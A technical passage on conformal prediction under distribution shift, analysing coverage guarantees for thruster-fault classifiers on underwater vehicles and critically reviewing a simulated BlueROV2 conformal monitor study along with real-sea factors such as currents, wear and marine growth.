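Siahkali and colleagues measured how shifts affect coverage and set size in image classifiers. They changed the appearance of test images, added noise, and set the target coverage at 80%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the original threshold covered 23.9% of the most heavily altered images, with an average of 0.41 labels per set. A threshold reset on labelled images from the altered data covered 80.3%, with an average of 5.52 labels out of ten. Sets that ignored the image would need eight labels to reach 80%, so the classifier still had some information,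 though not much. On mildly altered CIFAR-10 photographs, resetting the threshold raised coverage from 75.9% to 80.2% and increased the average set size only from 0.91 labels to 1.02.

Prediction intervals for numbers have the same limit. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict the heating load of simulated buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25%, then tested them at 40%. The tree-based models repeated the value they had learned at 25%. One conformal method using such a model predicted 22.8 kWh/m² on average, but the true average was 25.4. Its intervals covered 4% of the buildings instead of 95%, because calibration had widened them only enough for the old range. Labels from the new buildings would allow wider intervals, but the model would still make the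 same prediction at 30% glazing as at 40%.

Before recalibrating a thruster monitor, it makes sense to check how the classifier ranks the true fault on new labelled readings. If the true fault is usually among the top two or three labels, a new threshold will probably give short, useful sets. If its rank looks random, the classifier needs retraining.

### What stays the same in each kind of shift

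The bounds apply to any shift, but the possible remedies depend on which probabilities the shift leaves unchanged. The thruster examples below are constructed; how a real vehicle's readings change at sea has to be measured.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of the inputs X changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose a vehicle makes mostly straight runs during calibration and mostly turns on its mission. Suppose also that the classifier's inputs include the commanded thrusts and the vehicle's motion, and that each fault is as likely as before given the same readings. If coverage is 95% on straight runs and 70% in turns, it averages 90% over a calibration set with 80% straight runs and 20% turns, but 80% over a mission with 40% straight runs and 60% turns.

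A team that knows the mission plan can reduce this shift when it collects the data. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) similarly advise matching the starting positions and speeds of the calibration flights for a drone's warning system to those expected in use.

Under **label shift**, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs given each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. Engineers who inject faults may produce a dataset in which half the readings are faulty, whereas at sea perhaps one in twenty is. If a common threshold covers 97% of fault-free readings and 83% of faulty ones, overall coverage is 90% on the injected-fault data and 96% at sea. Coverage of faulty readings is still 83%, so the higher overall figure does not reflect any improvement on faults. Class-conditional thresholds,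 which are set separately for each label, avoid this problem.

In this kind of shift, the distribution of inputs given the label, P(X | Y), changes. Marine growth on the hull or a current against the vehicle slows it, which makes healthy thrusters appear weak. Suppose that in the tank, a 10% shortfall in thrust appears in 2% of healthy readings and 40% of readings with a partial loss, and that the two conditions are equally common. The probability that a reading with this shortfall comes from a partial loss is then 0.40/0.42, or 95%. After the hull fouls, 40% of healthy readings also show the shortfall, and the probability drops to 50%.

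Healthy thrusters now produce different readings, so this is not label shift. The same reading also now implies different fault probabilities, so it isn't covariate shift either. Engineers can correct for a known covariate or label shift by reweighting the calibration scores, but Siahkali and colleagues note that reweighting by the inputs is not generally enough when the distribution of inputs for a given label changes.

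If a shift moves the inputs but leaves the label frequencies unchanged, coverage changes by at most C · L · ρ, where ρ is the furthest that the shift moves any input, L is the most that a score can change per unit of input movement, and C is the peak density of the calibration scores. In the normal example, C is 0.40 and the scores move by L · ρ = 1, so coverage is at least 50%, close to the 52% given by the total variation bound. An engineer might be able to estimate ρ from the strongest expected current, which is an advantage over total variation. However, a safe upper limit on L for a deep network may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

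Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on what the vehicle measures. If the classifier received the speed of the water current as an input, a stronger current could be an ordinary covariate shift, provided the calibration data included some currents of that strength. Without that input, the same current changes the relation between the other readings and the fault. Lawal and colleagues describe a roadside air-quality sensor in Italy for which winter weather and ageing both changed the relation between its signals and the true carbon monoxide level. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any one input, so a simple range check would have flagged few of them. Yet in one run, a conformal method with a 95% target covered between 86% and 93% of the values in each month from December to March.

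Correcting for covariate shift requires overlap between the calibration and deployment data. If the vehicle performs a manoeuvre with no counterpart in the calibration data, there are no calibration scores from that region, even if P(Y | X) is unchanged. Barber and colleagues state that when new data bear no resemblance to the old, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. A real mission could easily combine new manoeuvres, rarer faults and a fouled hull, and correcting for only one kind of shift would not then restore the guarantee.

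### Shifts that raise coverage or leave it alone

Scores can also fall after a shift. If the true-label scores in the normal example drop by one standard deviation, coverage rises from 90% to 99%, although the total variation distance is again 0.38. The distance measures how much the distribution has changed, not whether the change raises or lowers coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove an upper limit. If there are no ties, coverage exceeds its target by less than the weighted sum in their lower limit plus the new reading's normalized weight. They add that predicting whether coverage will rise or fall requires knowing more about the shift.

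Over-coverage is safer than under-coverage, but it makes the sets larger than they need to be. Lawal and colleagues report an extreme case from a simulated ship's gas turbine. They trained a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, at speeds up to 21 knots and tested it at 24 to 27 knots. With default settings, its intervals covered every value but were twice as wide as the entire range of the quantity it was predicting.

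A large change in the inputs may also leave coverage unchanged. Suppose the tank is at 20 °C, the sea is at 5 °C, and the classifier's inputs include a water temperature that has no influence on its output. The two sets of inputs never overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and a bound based on the inputs guarantees nothing. If the cold changes nothing else, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage stays at 90%. For this reason, Barber and colleagues state their theorem in terms of scores. They also give a regression example in which successive inputs depend on each other. Swapping two data points visibly changes the data, but the effect on the prediction errors shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

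Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage requires only that the threshold be close to the right quantile of the new score. Exchangeability is one way to ensure this, but not the only way. In an example from Paul and Kuchibhotla, the m calibration scores are fixed values evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and the new score is drawn uniformly from that range. Each calibration score alone is at the maximum total variation distance from the new score, but together they closely match its distribution. With a slightly raised threshold, Paul and Kuchibhotla's result guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus 3/(2m), or 89.5% for 300 scores. Calibration data from many different missions may work the same way if the pool as a whole resembles the next mission.

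### Faults missing from the label list

A prediction set can contain only labels from the classifier's label list. If two thrusters fail at once on the six-thruster vehicle with 13 labels, no label describes the condition, so the set misses it at every threshold, including an infinite one that admits every label.

If a share π of readings come from faults not on the classifier's label list, those readings have no coverage, so overall coverage is (1 − π) times the coverage on the rest. With π = 5% and 90% coverage on the listed conditions, overall coverage is 85.5%. Raising coverage on the listed conditions to 94.7% would bring the total to 90%, but it would enlarge the prediction sets for listed faults without covering any unlisted ones. Once more than 10% of readings come from unlisted faults, no threshold can achieve 90% overall coverage.

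Coverage is less likely to fall when the model predicts a number instead of naming a fault. Lawal and colleagues trained models to estimate the remaining life of simulated turbofan engines with one type of fault, then tested them on engines that could have a second, unseen type. Split conformal prediction still covered 94% of the values, against a 95% target. An engine with an unfamiliar fault still has some number of remaining cycles, which an interval can contain by luck or by being wide, but a list of known fault names cannot include an unseen fault.

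A fault that isn't among the classifier's labels can still produce a non-empty prediction set. If two thrusters fail together, the classifier might give one of them a high probability and return only that label. An operator who acted on it would switch off one faulty thruster and leave the other running.

Engineers can add a label such as "other fault" and calibrate it on examples of unusual failures. Class-conditional calibration then gives the usual coverage guarantee for that label, but only if future unusual failures are exchangeable with the examples. This assumption is hard to defend for faults nobody has seen. It is more realistic for failures that engineers can list but don't need to tell apart, such as the 15 possible pairs of failed thrusters on a six-thruster vehicle, which they can reproduce in a tank.

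## A simulated vehicle with a conformal monitor

Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, built a thruster-fault classifier for a simulated underwater vehicle and added a monitor that uses conformal scores to decide whether to trust each diagnosis. They measured how often the monitor accepted right and wrong diagnoses, and how many missions the vehicle completed. They did not form prediction sets or measure coverage, so their results show how well conformal scores filter out bad diagnoses but not whether the 90% guarantee holds.

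### The vehicle and its 22 labels

The BlueROV2 is a small remotely operated vehicle with two vertical thrusters and four horizontal ones. The horizontal thrusters sit at 45 degrees, so the vehicle can still move forward and steer if one weakens. Stojcsics and colleagues ran it in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with software that let it follow waypoints without a pilot.

The classifier receives 13 numbers once a second: the six thruster commands, the six thruster speeds in revolutions per minute, and the commanded heading change. It does not receive the vehicle's position or measured motion. Its labels depend on each thruster's efficiency, roughly the share of normal thrust it still delivers.

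| Condition | Labels | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One horizontal thruster at 50–90% | 16 (four thrusters, four bands of ten points) | Reduce the paired thruster to match |
| One horizontal thruster below 50% | 4 | Switch off that thruster and its pair |
| A vertical thruster below 90% | 1 | Warn, and surface if the warning persists |
| All thrusters at 90% or above | 1 | None |

If a thruster drops to 63%, the correct label is its 60–70% band, and the software runs the paired thruster at 65%. A correct label leaves an imbalance of at most five points. Choosing the next band up can leave an imbalance of up to 15 points, which is still much better than weakening the wrong pair. The published accuracy figures count both mistakes equally.

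The classifier has three hidden layers of 256, 32 and 16 units, with about 12,700 parameters in total, so it could easily run on a vehicle's own computer.

### Distances, credibility and confidence

The monitor has a second network that turns each reading into a point in space, called an embedding. The monitor scores a label by how close this point lies to the points for earlier readings with that label, instead of using the classifier's softmax values.

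Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, took the embedding from the classifier's second-to-last layer. In *Assurance monitoring of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems using inductive conformal prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) trained a separate "siamese" network to produce the embedding. This network maps two readings at a time to points, using the same weights for both. Training pulls the two points together if the readings share a label and otherwise pushes them apart until they are a set distance from each other. The BlueROV2 monitor uses a siamese network with the same hidden layers as the classifier, so each reading becomes a point with 16 coordinates.

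The monitor then works in four steps:

1. Before the mission, engineers average the embeddings of all training readings with a given label. This average is the label's centroid.
2. For a new reading x and a candidate label y, the nonconformity score is s(x, y) = (distance from x to y's centroid) / (distance from x to the nearest other centroid).
3. The label's conformal p-value is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as s(x, y). A small p-value means that the label fits this reading worse than the true label fitted most calibration readings.
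4. The p-value of the classifier's chosen label is its "credibility". One minus the largest p-value among the other labels is its "confidence".

Suppose a reading lies at distance 2 from the centroid of "thruster 3, 60–70%" and at distance 4 from the next nearest centroid. The two labels score 0.5 and 2. If the classifier has chosen the first label, and 62% of calibration scores are at least 0.5 and 5% are at least 2, then credibility is 0.62 and confidence is 0.95.

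This confidence is not a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right. A prediction set at miscoverage level α contains every label whose p-value exceeds α, so a confidence of 0.95 means that all the other labels drop out of the set once α reaches 0.05. (The usual definition of the p-value adds one to both the count and the total, which makes no practical difference with thousands of calibration scores.)

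Boursinos and Koutsoukos's 2021 method formed prediction sets. It accepted a set with one label, raised an alarm and asked for human help when a set had several, and treated an empty set as a sign that the input might be unfamiliar. The BlueROV2 monitor instead only accepts or rejects the classifier's label. This is simpler for an autonomous vehicle, but it discards the short list of possible labels that could guide a follow-up test.

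### The acceptance rule

The monitor accepts a diagnosis if a weighted sum, a × credibility + b × confidence, exceeds a threshold θ. Stojcsics and colleagues chose the weights and threshold with a risk–coverage curve, on which each value of θ gives one point. "Coverage" here means the acceptance rate, the share of diagnoses that the monitor accepts, rather than what it usually means in conformal prediction. "Risk" is the error rate among the accepted diagnoses. If a monitor accepts 80 of 100 diagnoses and four of the 80 are wrong, its acceptance rate is 80% and its risk is 5%.

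The acceptance rate can also differ from its target on new data. In slides on classifiers that can decline to answer, Dietterich (2021) shows that thresholds set on training data miss the intended acceptance rate on test images, and recommends setting them on a separate calibration set.

Stojcsics and colleagues collected eight further simulated sequences and searched for the weights that gave the lowest average risk along the curve. (Their printed formula for risk counts correct classifications as errors, evidently a slip.) The result was a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, and in the later tests they used a threshold of −0.1:

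accept if 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

The negative weight means that higher confidence counts against a diagnosis. Three invented readings show the effect.

| Situation | Credibility | Confidence | Weighted sum | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen label fits and no other does | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.27 | yes |
| No label fits well | 0.15 | 0.99 | −0.16 | no |
| Another label fits far better | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.04 | yes |

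The third result looks wrong. Stojcsics and colleagues interpret low credibility with low confidence as a sign that a different label could be more credible, yet their rule accepts the classifier's label in that case.

The search could produce such a rule because confidence rarely varies. Only the label with the nearest centroid can score below 1, so when the classifier chooses that label, all the others have small p-values. If the embedding network picked the wrong centroid for 7% of calibration readings, confidence would always be at least 0.93 when the two networks agree. The rule would then in effect require only a credibility above roughly 0.2. Confidence drops much lower only when the networks disagree, and the eight sequences may have contained few such readings. Requiring the networks to agree would close the gap without extra computation.

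### 349 runs and 60 missions

The training and calibration data came from 349 simulated runs of 300 seconds, with one reading per second. Stojcsics and colleagues dropped the first 20 seconds of each run, when the software was starting up, which left 97,720 readings. They shuffled these and put 80% into the training set and 20%, about 19,500, into the calibration set. The classifier was right on 92.5% of training readings and 92.6% of calibration readings.

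For the final test, Stojcsics and colleagues simulated 60 missions with five waypoints each, three missions for each of the 20 horizontal-thruster faults. These missions had sharper turns than the earlier runs. The classifier's accuracy fell to 84.05%, roughly doubling its error rate from 7.4% to 16%. They kept the full monitor's threshold at −0.1 throughout and compared the monitor with two simpler filters and with no filter.

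| Filter | Rejected | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 84.05% | 84.05% |
| Softmax value above 0.99 | 81.24% | 21.45% | 33.24% |
| Credibility above 0.6 | 29.50% | 91.64% | 92.37% |
| Full monitor | 12.54% | 98.37% | 93.85% |

The rows for the full monitor and the softmax filter add up only if "recall" is the share of the classifier's correct diagnoses that the monitor accepts, and "accuracy" is the share of all diagnoses that are either correct and accepted or wrong and rejected. Under these definitions, the full monitor would sort 10,000 diagnoses as follows.

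| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 8,268 | 137 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 478 | 1,117 |

The monitor rejected 70% of the wrong diagnoses and under 2% of the correct ones. Among accepted diagnoses, the error rate was 5.5%, compared with 16% without the monitor. This is the best evidence in the study that distances in the embedding help identify when the classifier is wrong. But the 5.5% was measured on these missions, and conformal prediction puts no limit on the error rate because the weighted sum and its threshold came from a search on example data.

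Stojcsics and colleagues report that the monitor raises recall from 84.05% to 98.37%, but the two figures use different definitions of recall. Without a monitor, every correct diagnosis goes through, so recall starts at 100% under the definition that fits both cases, and adding the monitor lowers it slightly.

The softmax comparison is also weak evidence for the monitor. At a threshold of 0.99, the softmax filter had an error rate of about 3.9% among accepted diagnoses, lower than the full monitor's, but it rejected four out of five diagnoses. A classifier that divides probability among neighbouring ten-point bands will rarely assign 0.99 to one of them. A fair test would lower the softmax threshold until the filter accepted 87% of diagnoses, as the monitor did, and then compare the error rates.

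The printed figures for the credibility filter cannot all be right. A recall of 91.64% means that the correct diagnoses it accepted made up 77% of all diagnoses, but a rejection rate of 29.5% means that it accepted only 70.5%. A rejection rate of 22.4% would fit both the recall and the accuracy. If that is the correct figure, fewer than 1% of the diagnoses accepted on credibility alone were wrong, and the simpler filter would be a serious alternative to the full monitor for a vehicle that can wait for another reading.

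### Missions finished and missions lost

When the software ignored the faults, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions. When it diagnosed them and adjusted the thrusters, it failed in six. (One sentence in the paper attributes these six failures to missions without diagnosis, but the tables show the opposite.)

All six were severe losses of a rear thruster, with efficiency down to 41%. In both groups of three, the system identified the right thruster and severity and switched off both rear thrusters within about two seconds. The vehicle then couldn't complete the course in time. A less drastic response might have saved these missions, but a better classifier would not have.

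The system took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond to a fault. It responded to severe losses in 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on average, and to the mildest loss, at 86.5% efficiency, in 2.0 to 8.4 seconds depending on the thruster. The slow cases are also the least urgent, since the vehicle finished all its missions with that fault even without correction.

The vehicle's average distance from its planned path fell from 5.75 metres without the correction to 1.99 metres with it. Stojcsics and colleagues give 1.63 metres for the second figure, but that average leaves out the two faults for which every mission failed, while the 5.75 metres includes the failures. A healthy vehicle averaged 1.69 metres. (The summary table swaps the healthy vehicle's row with the corrected one.)

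The monitor's contribution to this improvement is unknown, because the software never acted on the classifier's diagnoses without it. The figures per reading suggest that it should help. In a 90-second mission, the software would accept about 14 wrong diagnoses without the monitor and about four with it. Whether the extra ten would have caused any missions to fail depends on how quickly the next correct reading would have reversed their effects.

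### What the test says about calibration

Stojcsics and colleagues do not report coverage for any target, though it would have been easy to measure. The true fault is known at every moment in the simulation, and the monitor already computes a p-value for every label, so coverage at a 90% target is the share of readings in which the true label's p-value exceeds 0.1.

When calibration and test readings are exchangeable, the true label's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.6 in 40% of readings. In the test missions it exceeded 0.6 in at least 54% of readings, regardless of whether the credibility filter's recall or its rejection rate is the misreported figure. True labels therefore tended to fit better in the test missions than in the calibration data, even though the classifier made twice as many errors.

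One likely reason is the choice of faults. The earlier runs covered efficiencies from 0% to 100%, including values such as 69% or 71% that are hard to place in a band because they are close to a border. The test missions used only 41%, 56.5%, 66.5%, 76.5% and 86.5%, all at least 3.5 points from a border. In a band ten points wide, 70% of possible efficiencies are closer to a border than that. Compared with the calibration runs, the missions had harder turns but easier faults, and the combined effect could raise or lower coverage at a 90% target.

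The shuffled split is a more basic problem, since readings from one run are not independent. With a random 80/20 split, 96% of calibration readings have a training reading from the same run within a second of them. The near-identical accuracy on the two sets is therefore weak evidence that the classifier copes with new runs. Stojcsics and colleagues attribute the later drop to 84% to the sharper turns, but some of the drop may have come from testing on runs the classifier had never seen.

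Splitting by run would have avoided this, but it would have left only about 70 runs for calibration, or roughly three for each of the 22 labels if every run had one fault. Setting a separate threshold for each label at 90% coverage requires at least nine runs per label.

The calibration readings also served as validation data while both networks were training. Engineers often use validation data to decide when to stop training, and Stojcsics and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they did, the score function depended on the calibration set, and the proof of coverage requires it to be independent. With 19,500 readings and such small networks, the effect is probably minor compared with the effect of the shuffled split.

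Boursinos and Koutsoukos acknowledged in 2021 that their method performs worse on sequential data, because a single reading may hold only part of the information needed for a confident decision. They suggested reading the sensors again until one label stands out. The BlueROV2 monitor evaluates each second's reading separately.

The 60 missions test only a mild distribution shift. The turns were sharper than in calibration, but the vehicle, water, sensors and thruster model were the same. The study has no figures for the monitor at the same threshold on missions with ordinary turns, so the shift's effect on the monitor itself is unknown.

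The simulation represents every kind of damage with a single efficiency figure. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists mechanical wear, marine growth, corrosion and tangled debris as causes of lost thrust. These need not affect a motor in the same way. A propeller with a broken blade might turn at its normal speed but produce less thrust, while a tangled one slows down. A classifier that receives only commands and speeds could be much worse at recognising the broken blade than the tangled propeller.

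### When a rejected fault counts as nominal

Stojcsics and colleagues describe the response to a rejected diagnosis in three ways. In the general explanation, the monitor raises an alarm. Their general algorithm returns "No decision". The version written for the BlueROV2 returns "Nominal State", with a note that the classifier's output is not trustworthy. Software that acts only on that state can't distinguish a rejected fault from a healthy vehicle.

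There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a false alarm about a severe fault would switch off two of the four horizontal thrusters, and a new reading arrives a second later. If the monitor rejected each reading independently at the measured rate of 12.5%, the average wait for an accepted one would be a fraction of a second. Even at a rejection rate of 90%, it would be nine seconds.

Rejections after a shift are unlikely to be independent, though. If weed round the propeller makes one reading look unfamiliar, it will probably do the same to the next hundred. Suppose the true-label scores follow a standard normal distribution in calibration, and the monitor accepts a diagnosis only when its credibility is above 0.2. Without a shift, it rejects 20% of correct diagnoses. If the scores rise by one standard deviation at sea, it rejects 56%, and if they rise by two, 88%. The vehicle would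 then report a nominal state for most of the mission, even if the classifier named the right thruster every time.

The rule also affects what the 93.85% accuracy means. That figure counts every rejected wrong diagnosis as a success, but returning "nominal" when the thruster is faulty misses the fault. The returned state was certainly correct in the 82.7% of cases where the monitor accepted a correct diagnosis. The study does not report how many rejected readings came from a healthy vehicle, so the share of correct returned states could be anywhere from 82.7% to 95.2%. At the lower end, the monitored system would report the vehicle's condition slightly less accurately than the classifier alone.

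Keeping "rejected" as a separate state would fix the most serious part of this problem. The vehicle could then respond to a run of rejections with a safer action than continuing, and engineers could see the rejection rate rise.

### Later versions and real hardware

No hardware or sea trial of this monitor appears to have been published. Stojcsics and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they planned to move the software onto a real BlueROV2. Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, a later page from the same group, describes the software as prepared for the real vehicle, but its demonstrations are simulations. The page also reports, without giving figures, that an updated monitor eliminates most false fault classifications.

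*Challenge Problem 2*, a project page that cites the study, also presents thruster diagnosis as a simulation. One thruster drops to 79% efficiency after 50 seconds, and the system detects the drop within one to five seconds. Boursinos's dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, extends the method by combining p-values from several successive readings, which addresses the weakness of judging each second alone. The dissertation's abstract does not mention a vehicle trial.

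The project did involve an autonomous underwater vehicle at an earlier stage. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, reported that the team had integrated learned components and Vanderbilt's assurance tools into a demonstration vehicle (DARPA, 2020). The announcement describes a perception task and came more than a year before the thruster study.

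## What changes for a vehicle at sea

In the BlueROV2 simulation, the vehicle made sharper turns in testing than in calibration, but the water stayed the same. A real vehicle is also subject to currents, salt water, marine growth and sensor drift. Several groups have tested fault detectors and classifiers under such changes, but they report accuracy, false alarms or detection times rather than the coverage of prediction sets, so any effect on coverage has to be inferred.

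The table lists the main changes for a classifier that receives thruster commands, motor speeds, motor currents and the vehicle's measured motion. Its entries are based on physical reasoning, not measurements. "Neither" marks a change that is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

| Change | Effect on the readings | Effect on the true label's score | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speed or manoeuvre | Commands and motor speeds leave the calibrated range | Hard to predict, because the classifier is extrapolating | Covariate, if the inputs describe the manoeuvre fully |
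| Water current | The vehicle moves differently for the same commands | Rises for "no fault" if healthy thrusters look weak | Neither |
| Denser or deeper water | Thrust, motor load and buoyancy change slightly | Usually a small change | Neither |
| New payload or trim | The vehicle responds differently, and some thrusters work harder | Rises for "no fault" | Neither |
| Marine growth or wear | Less motion and more motor current for the same command | Rises for "no fault" | Neither |
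| Entangled debris | The motor slows and draws more current | Unchanged if calibration included similar tangles | Label, if only the frequency changes |
| Sensor drift | One reading gains an offset | Rises or falls | Neither |
| Turbidity or acoustic noise | Estimates of the vehicle's motion become less accurate | Rises, because different faults look more alike | Neither |

### Speed and pitch

A small change in speed can greatly reduce the accuracy of a thruster fault classifier. Yin, Wang and colleagues tested a classifier that chooses among five fault severities, from 0% to 40%, in *A Transferable Thruster Fault Diagnosis Approach for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2022). They used four forward speeds between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second, with 50 training and 50 test samples of each severity at every speed. The basic classifier draws a boundary around the training samples of each class.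 It classified every test sample correctly when the training and test speeds matched. When they differed, its accuracy averaged 31% over the twelve pairs of speeds, with a range of 23.2% to 41.2%. Random guessing would score 20%. Even a difference of 0.1 metres per second reduced accuracy to between 26.0% and 41.2%.

These accuracies limit coverage in one common case. Suppose a softmax classifier behaved the same way, and its 90% threshold at the calibration speed was below 0.5. A label would need a softmax value above 0.5 to enter the prediction set, and only one label can have that. Every set would contain the top label or nothing, so coverage at a new speed could not exceed accuracy and would average at most 31%. With a higher threshold, sets could contain several labels, and coverage could exceed accuracy.

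Yin and colleagues rescaled the classifier's input features for each speed. Accuracy rose to between 68.0% and 81.2% when the method apparently used the correct scale for the test speed, and to between 58.0% and 78.0% when it had to estimate that scale from another speed. Each classifier had trained at a single speed, so the test was harder than ordinary practice. A team that collected data at all four speeds would probably avoid much of the loss in accuracy.

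A similar problem appeared at sea in July 2021, when a University College London team tested an anomaly detector on an underwater glider off Mallorca. A glider moves by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn the rising and sinking into forward motion. JERICO-S3's *JS3 CALL1 REF 4020 FRONTIERS Final Project Report* (2023) describes the test, which was part of ALADDIN, a project on detecting faults in marine vehicles. The detector, a neural network trained on earlier glider deployments, gives each dive an anomaly score. The crew set the glider's pitch to 30 degrees, then 18, then 26. The training data did not include the first two settings, and the detector returned high scores for both although the glider was working normally.

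These false alarms came from a commanded change, which makes them easier to prevent than false alarms from the weather. Operators choose the pitch, so they can include every planned setting in the calibration data.

The detector also returned high scores when the crew removed a wing. The scores were about as high for the port wing as for the starboard wing, so their size did not indicate which one was missing. The project report's summary states that the system "correctly detected and identified" the simulated faults, but the technical results contain only anomaly scores and describe the diagnostic classifier as still in development. The test is therefore evidence only about detection, and the report gives no false-alarm or missed-fault rates.

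### Water currents and imperfect models

A water current pushes on a vehicle, and diagnostic software may attribute the push to a weak thruster. The method in *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* shows how this can happen, because it works with forces directly:

1. A moving horizon estimator compares the last few readings with the vehicle's equations of motion and calculates the extra force needed to explain any difference.
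2. A Gaussian process, trained on fault-free runs, predicts how much of this force comes from errors in the equations. The software subtracts the prediction.
3. For each thruster, a statistical test checks whether the remaining force over three seconds matches a loss of thrust. If several thrusters exceed the threshold, the software chooses the one with the highest test statistic.

If thruster j delivers a share λ_j of its normal thrust, the force left after step 2 is

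r = (λ_j − 1) · b_j u_j + c + noise,

where b_j u_j is the force and torque that the healthy thruster would produce and c is any outside force that the model does not predict. The method assumes that c is negligible. But if a current happens to produce c = −0.3 · b_j u_j, a healthy thruster gives the same residual as one at 70%.

The force need not be large. The test uses 75 readings and a threshold of 150. For motion along one axis, with a constant standard deviation σ, a steady force f that matches a thruster's push gives a test statistic of 75f²/σ². This exceeds 150 once f is greater than 1.4σ, or 2.8 newtons for the standard deviation of 2 newtons in one version of the method. A vehicle with a frontal area of 0.1 square metres and a drag coefficient of 1 would feel that force when holding position in a current of about 0.23 metres per second, just under half a knot.

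The experiments used a real vehicle, a VideoRay Defender with seven thrusters, in a laboratory tank 6.3 by 3.7 metres and 1.8 metres deep. In five runs with injected faults, the software identified the faulty thruster each time, taking about two seconds in one run. Five runs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tank had no current.

A comparison on data from one of these runs is more informative about deployment. Without the Gaussian process, the test statistics for several thrusters exceeded the threshold before the fault began. They were about as high as the statistics for real faults, so a higher threshold would not have separated false alarms from real faults.

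This is also evidence about the gap between simulators and vehicles. The equations of motion had parameters fitted to this vehicle, and the water was still, yet the remaining errors looked like thruster faults. A simulator that uses similar equations would omit the same effects from the training data it generates. A threshold set on simulated readings could therefore fail even in a calm tank. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, add that such models are hard to transfer between vehicles or sites because they depend on the vehicle's shape, its motion and the surrounding conditions. Their review covers the physical causes but does not measure errors.

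Yang, Lembke and colleagues (2023), in *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets*, tried to separate the effect of the current from that of a fault. Their algorithm uses a glider's track and heading to estimate both its own speed and the speed of the surrounding water. It raises an alarm if the glider's speed is outside a range set beforehand, 0.15 to 0.25 metres per second. It then compares its estimate of the current, F_L, with the glider's own estimate, F_M, and treats the alarm as probably false if the two disagree too much:

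|F_M − F_L| / (2 × the highest current speed in either estimate so far) > 1

As printed, this check can never cancel an alarm. The difference between two currents is at most the sum of their speeds, which is at most twice the higher speed, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Lowering the limit would make the check work, but it could then cancel real alarms.

Yang and colleagues applied the algorithm to four real deployments, and each alarm roughly matched the time of an anomaly identified by pilots or from recorded data. All four deployments contained anomalies, so the study does not provide a false-alarm rate for ordinary missions.

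### Density, ballast and payload

At a given propeller speed, thrust and the torque needed to turn the propeller are both proportional to water density. Seawater is about 2.5% denser than fresh water, so both rise by about 2.5% when a thruster moves from a freshwater tank to the sea. This is a small change for a classifier that sorts faults into ten-point bands, but it could matter near the border between two bands.

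A vehicle that displaces 11 litres gains about 2.7 newtons of lift when moving from fresh water to seawater. Unless the crew adds roughly 275 grams of ballast, the vertical thrusters have to push down throughout the mission. Buoyancy also changes with depth, because pressure compresses the hull and any foam floats, while the water becomes about half a percent denser at 1,000 metres.

The BlueROV2 classifier does not receive the vehicle's motion. A heavier payload would mainly change how often each command occurs and leave the motor's response to a command the same, which is close to a covariate shift. If a classifier also received the vehicle's acceleration, its inputs would show less acceleration for the same command, as they would with a weak thruster.

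The crew made such a change in the Mallorca test by moving 15.5-gram weights on the glider's wing rails, from two on the left and five on the right to five on the left and two on the right. Anomaly scores were relatively high from then until the end of the test, and the crew made further changes to the trim during that period. The team counted the new arrangement as a fault because it was deliberately wrong. If another crew moved weights to balance a new instrument, the scores might rise in the same way on a healthy vehicle.

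### Growth, wear and debris

Wear changes the readings slowly. Fourlas and Karras (2026), in *Prognosis of Mission-Aware Remaining Useful Life for ROV Thrusters*, simulate it with a wear level D that rises from 0 towards 1:

thrust = (1 − a·D) × thrust when new
motor current = (1 + b·D) × motor current when new

The constants a and b set how strongly wear affects each quantity. Suppose a thruster delivers 8% less thrust and draws 8% more current after a season of use. The BlueROV2 labels still class it as healthy because its efficiency is above 90%. But if the calibration data came only from new thrusters, the worn thruster's readings fit "no fault" less well than before, so the correct label's score rises. A prediction set might then contain a mild fault and omit "no fault".

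Fourlas and Karras assumed these two equations in their simulation and did not calibrate the rate of wear to a real thruster. Their work therefore supports the expected direction of the change but not its size or speed.

Living things can change a vehicle's behaviour much faster. In October 2022, a glider called Franklin aborted its dives twice, surfaced up to 40 minutes late and climbed slowly even with its buoyancy pump near the limit. Its pilot suspected either an obstruction on the port wing or remoras, which are fish that attach themselves to larger animals by suction. On a vehicle with thrusters, a remora would add drag and make healthy thrusters look weak. The classifier would probably have no label for an attached remora.

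Fishing line round a propeller is a thruster fault that may be far more common in a harbour than in a test tank. If engineers calibrated on the same kind of tangle, only its frequency has changed, and class-conditional thresholds remain valid. Kelp or netting might load the motor differently, and then even those thresholds may fail.

### Sensors, turbidity and sound

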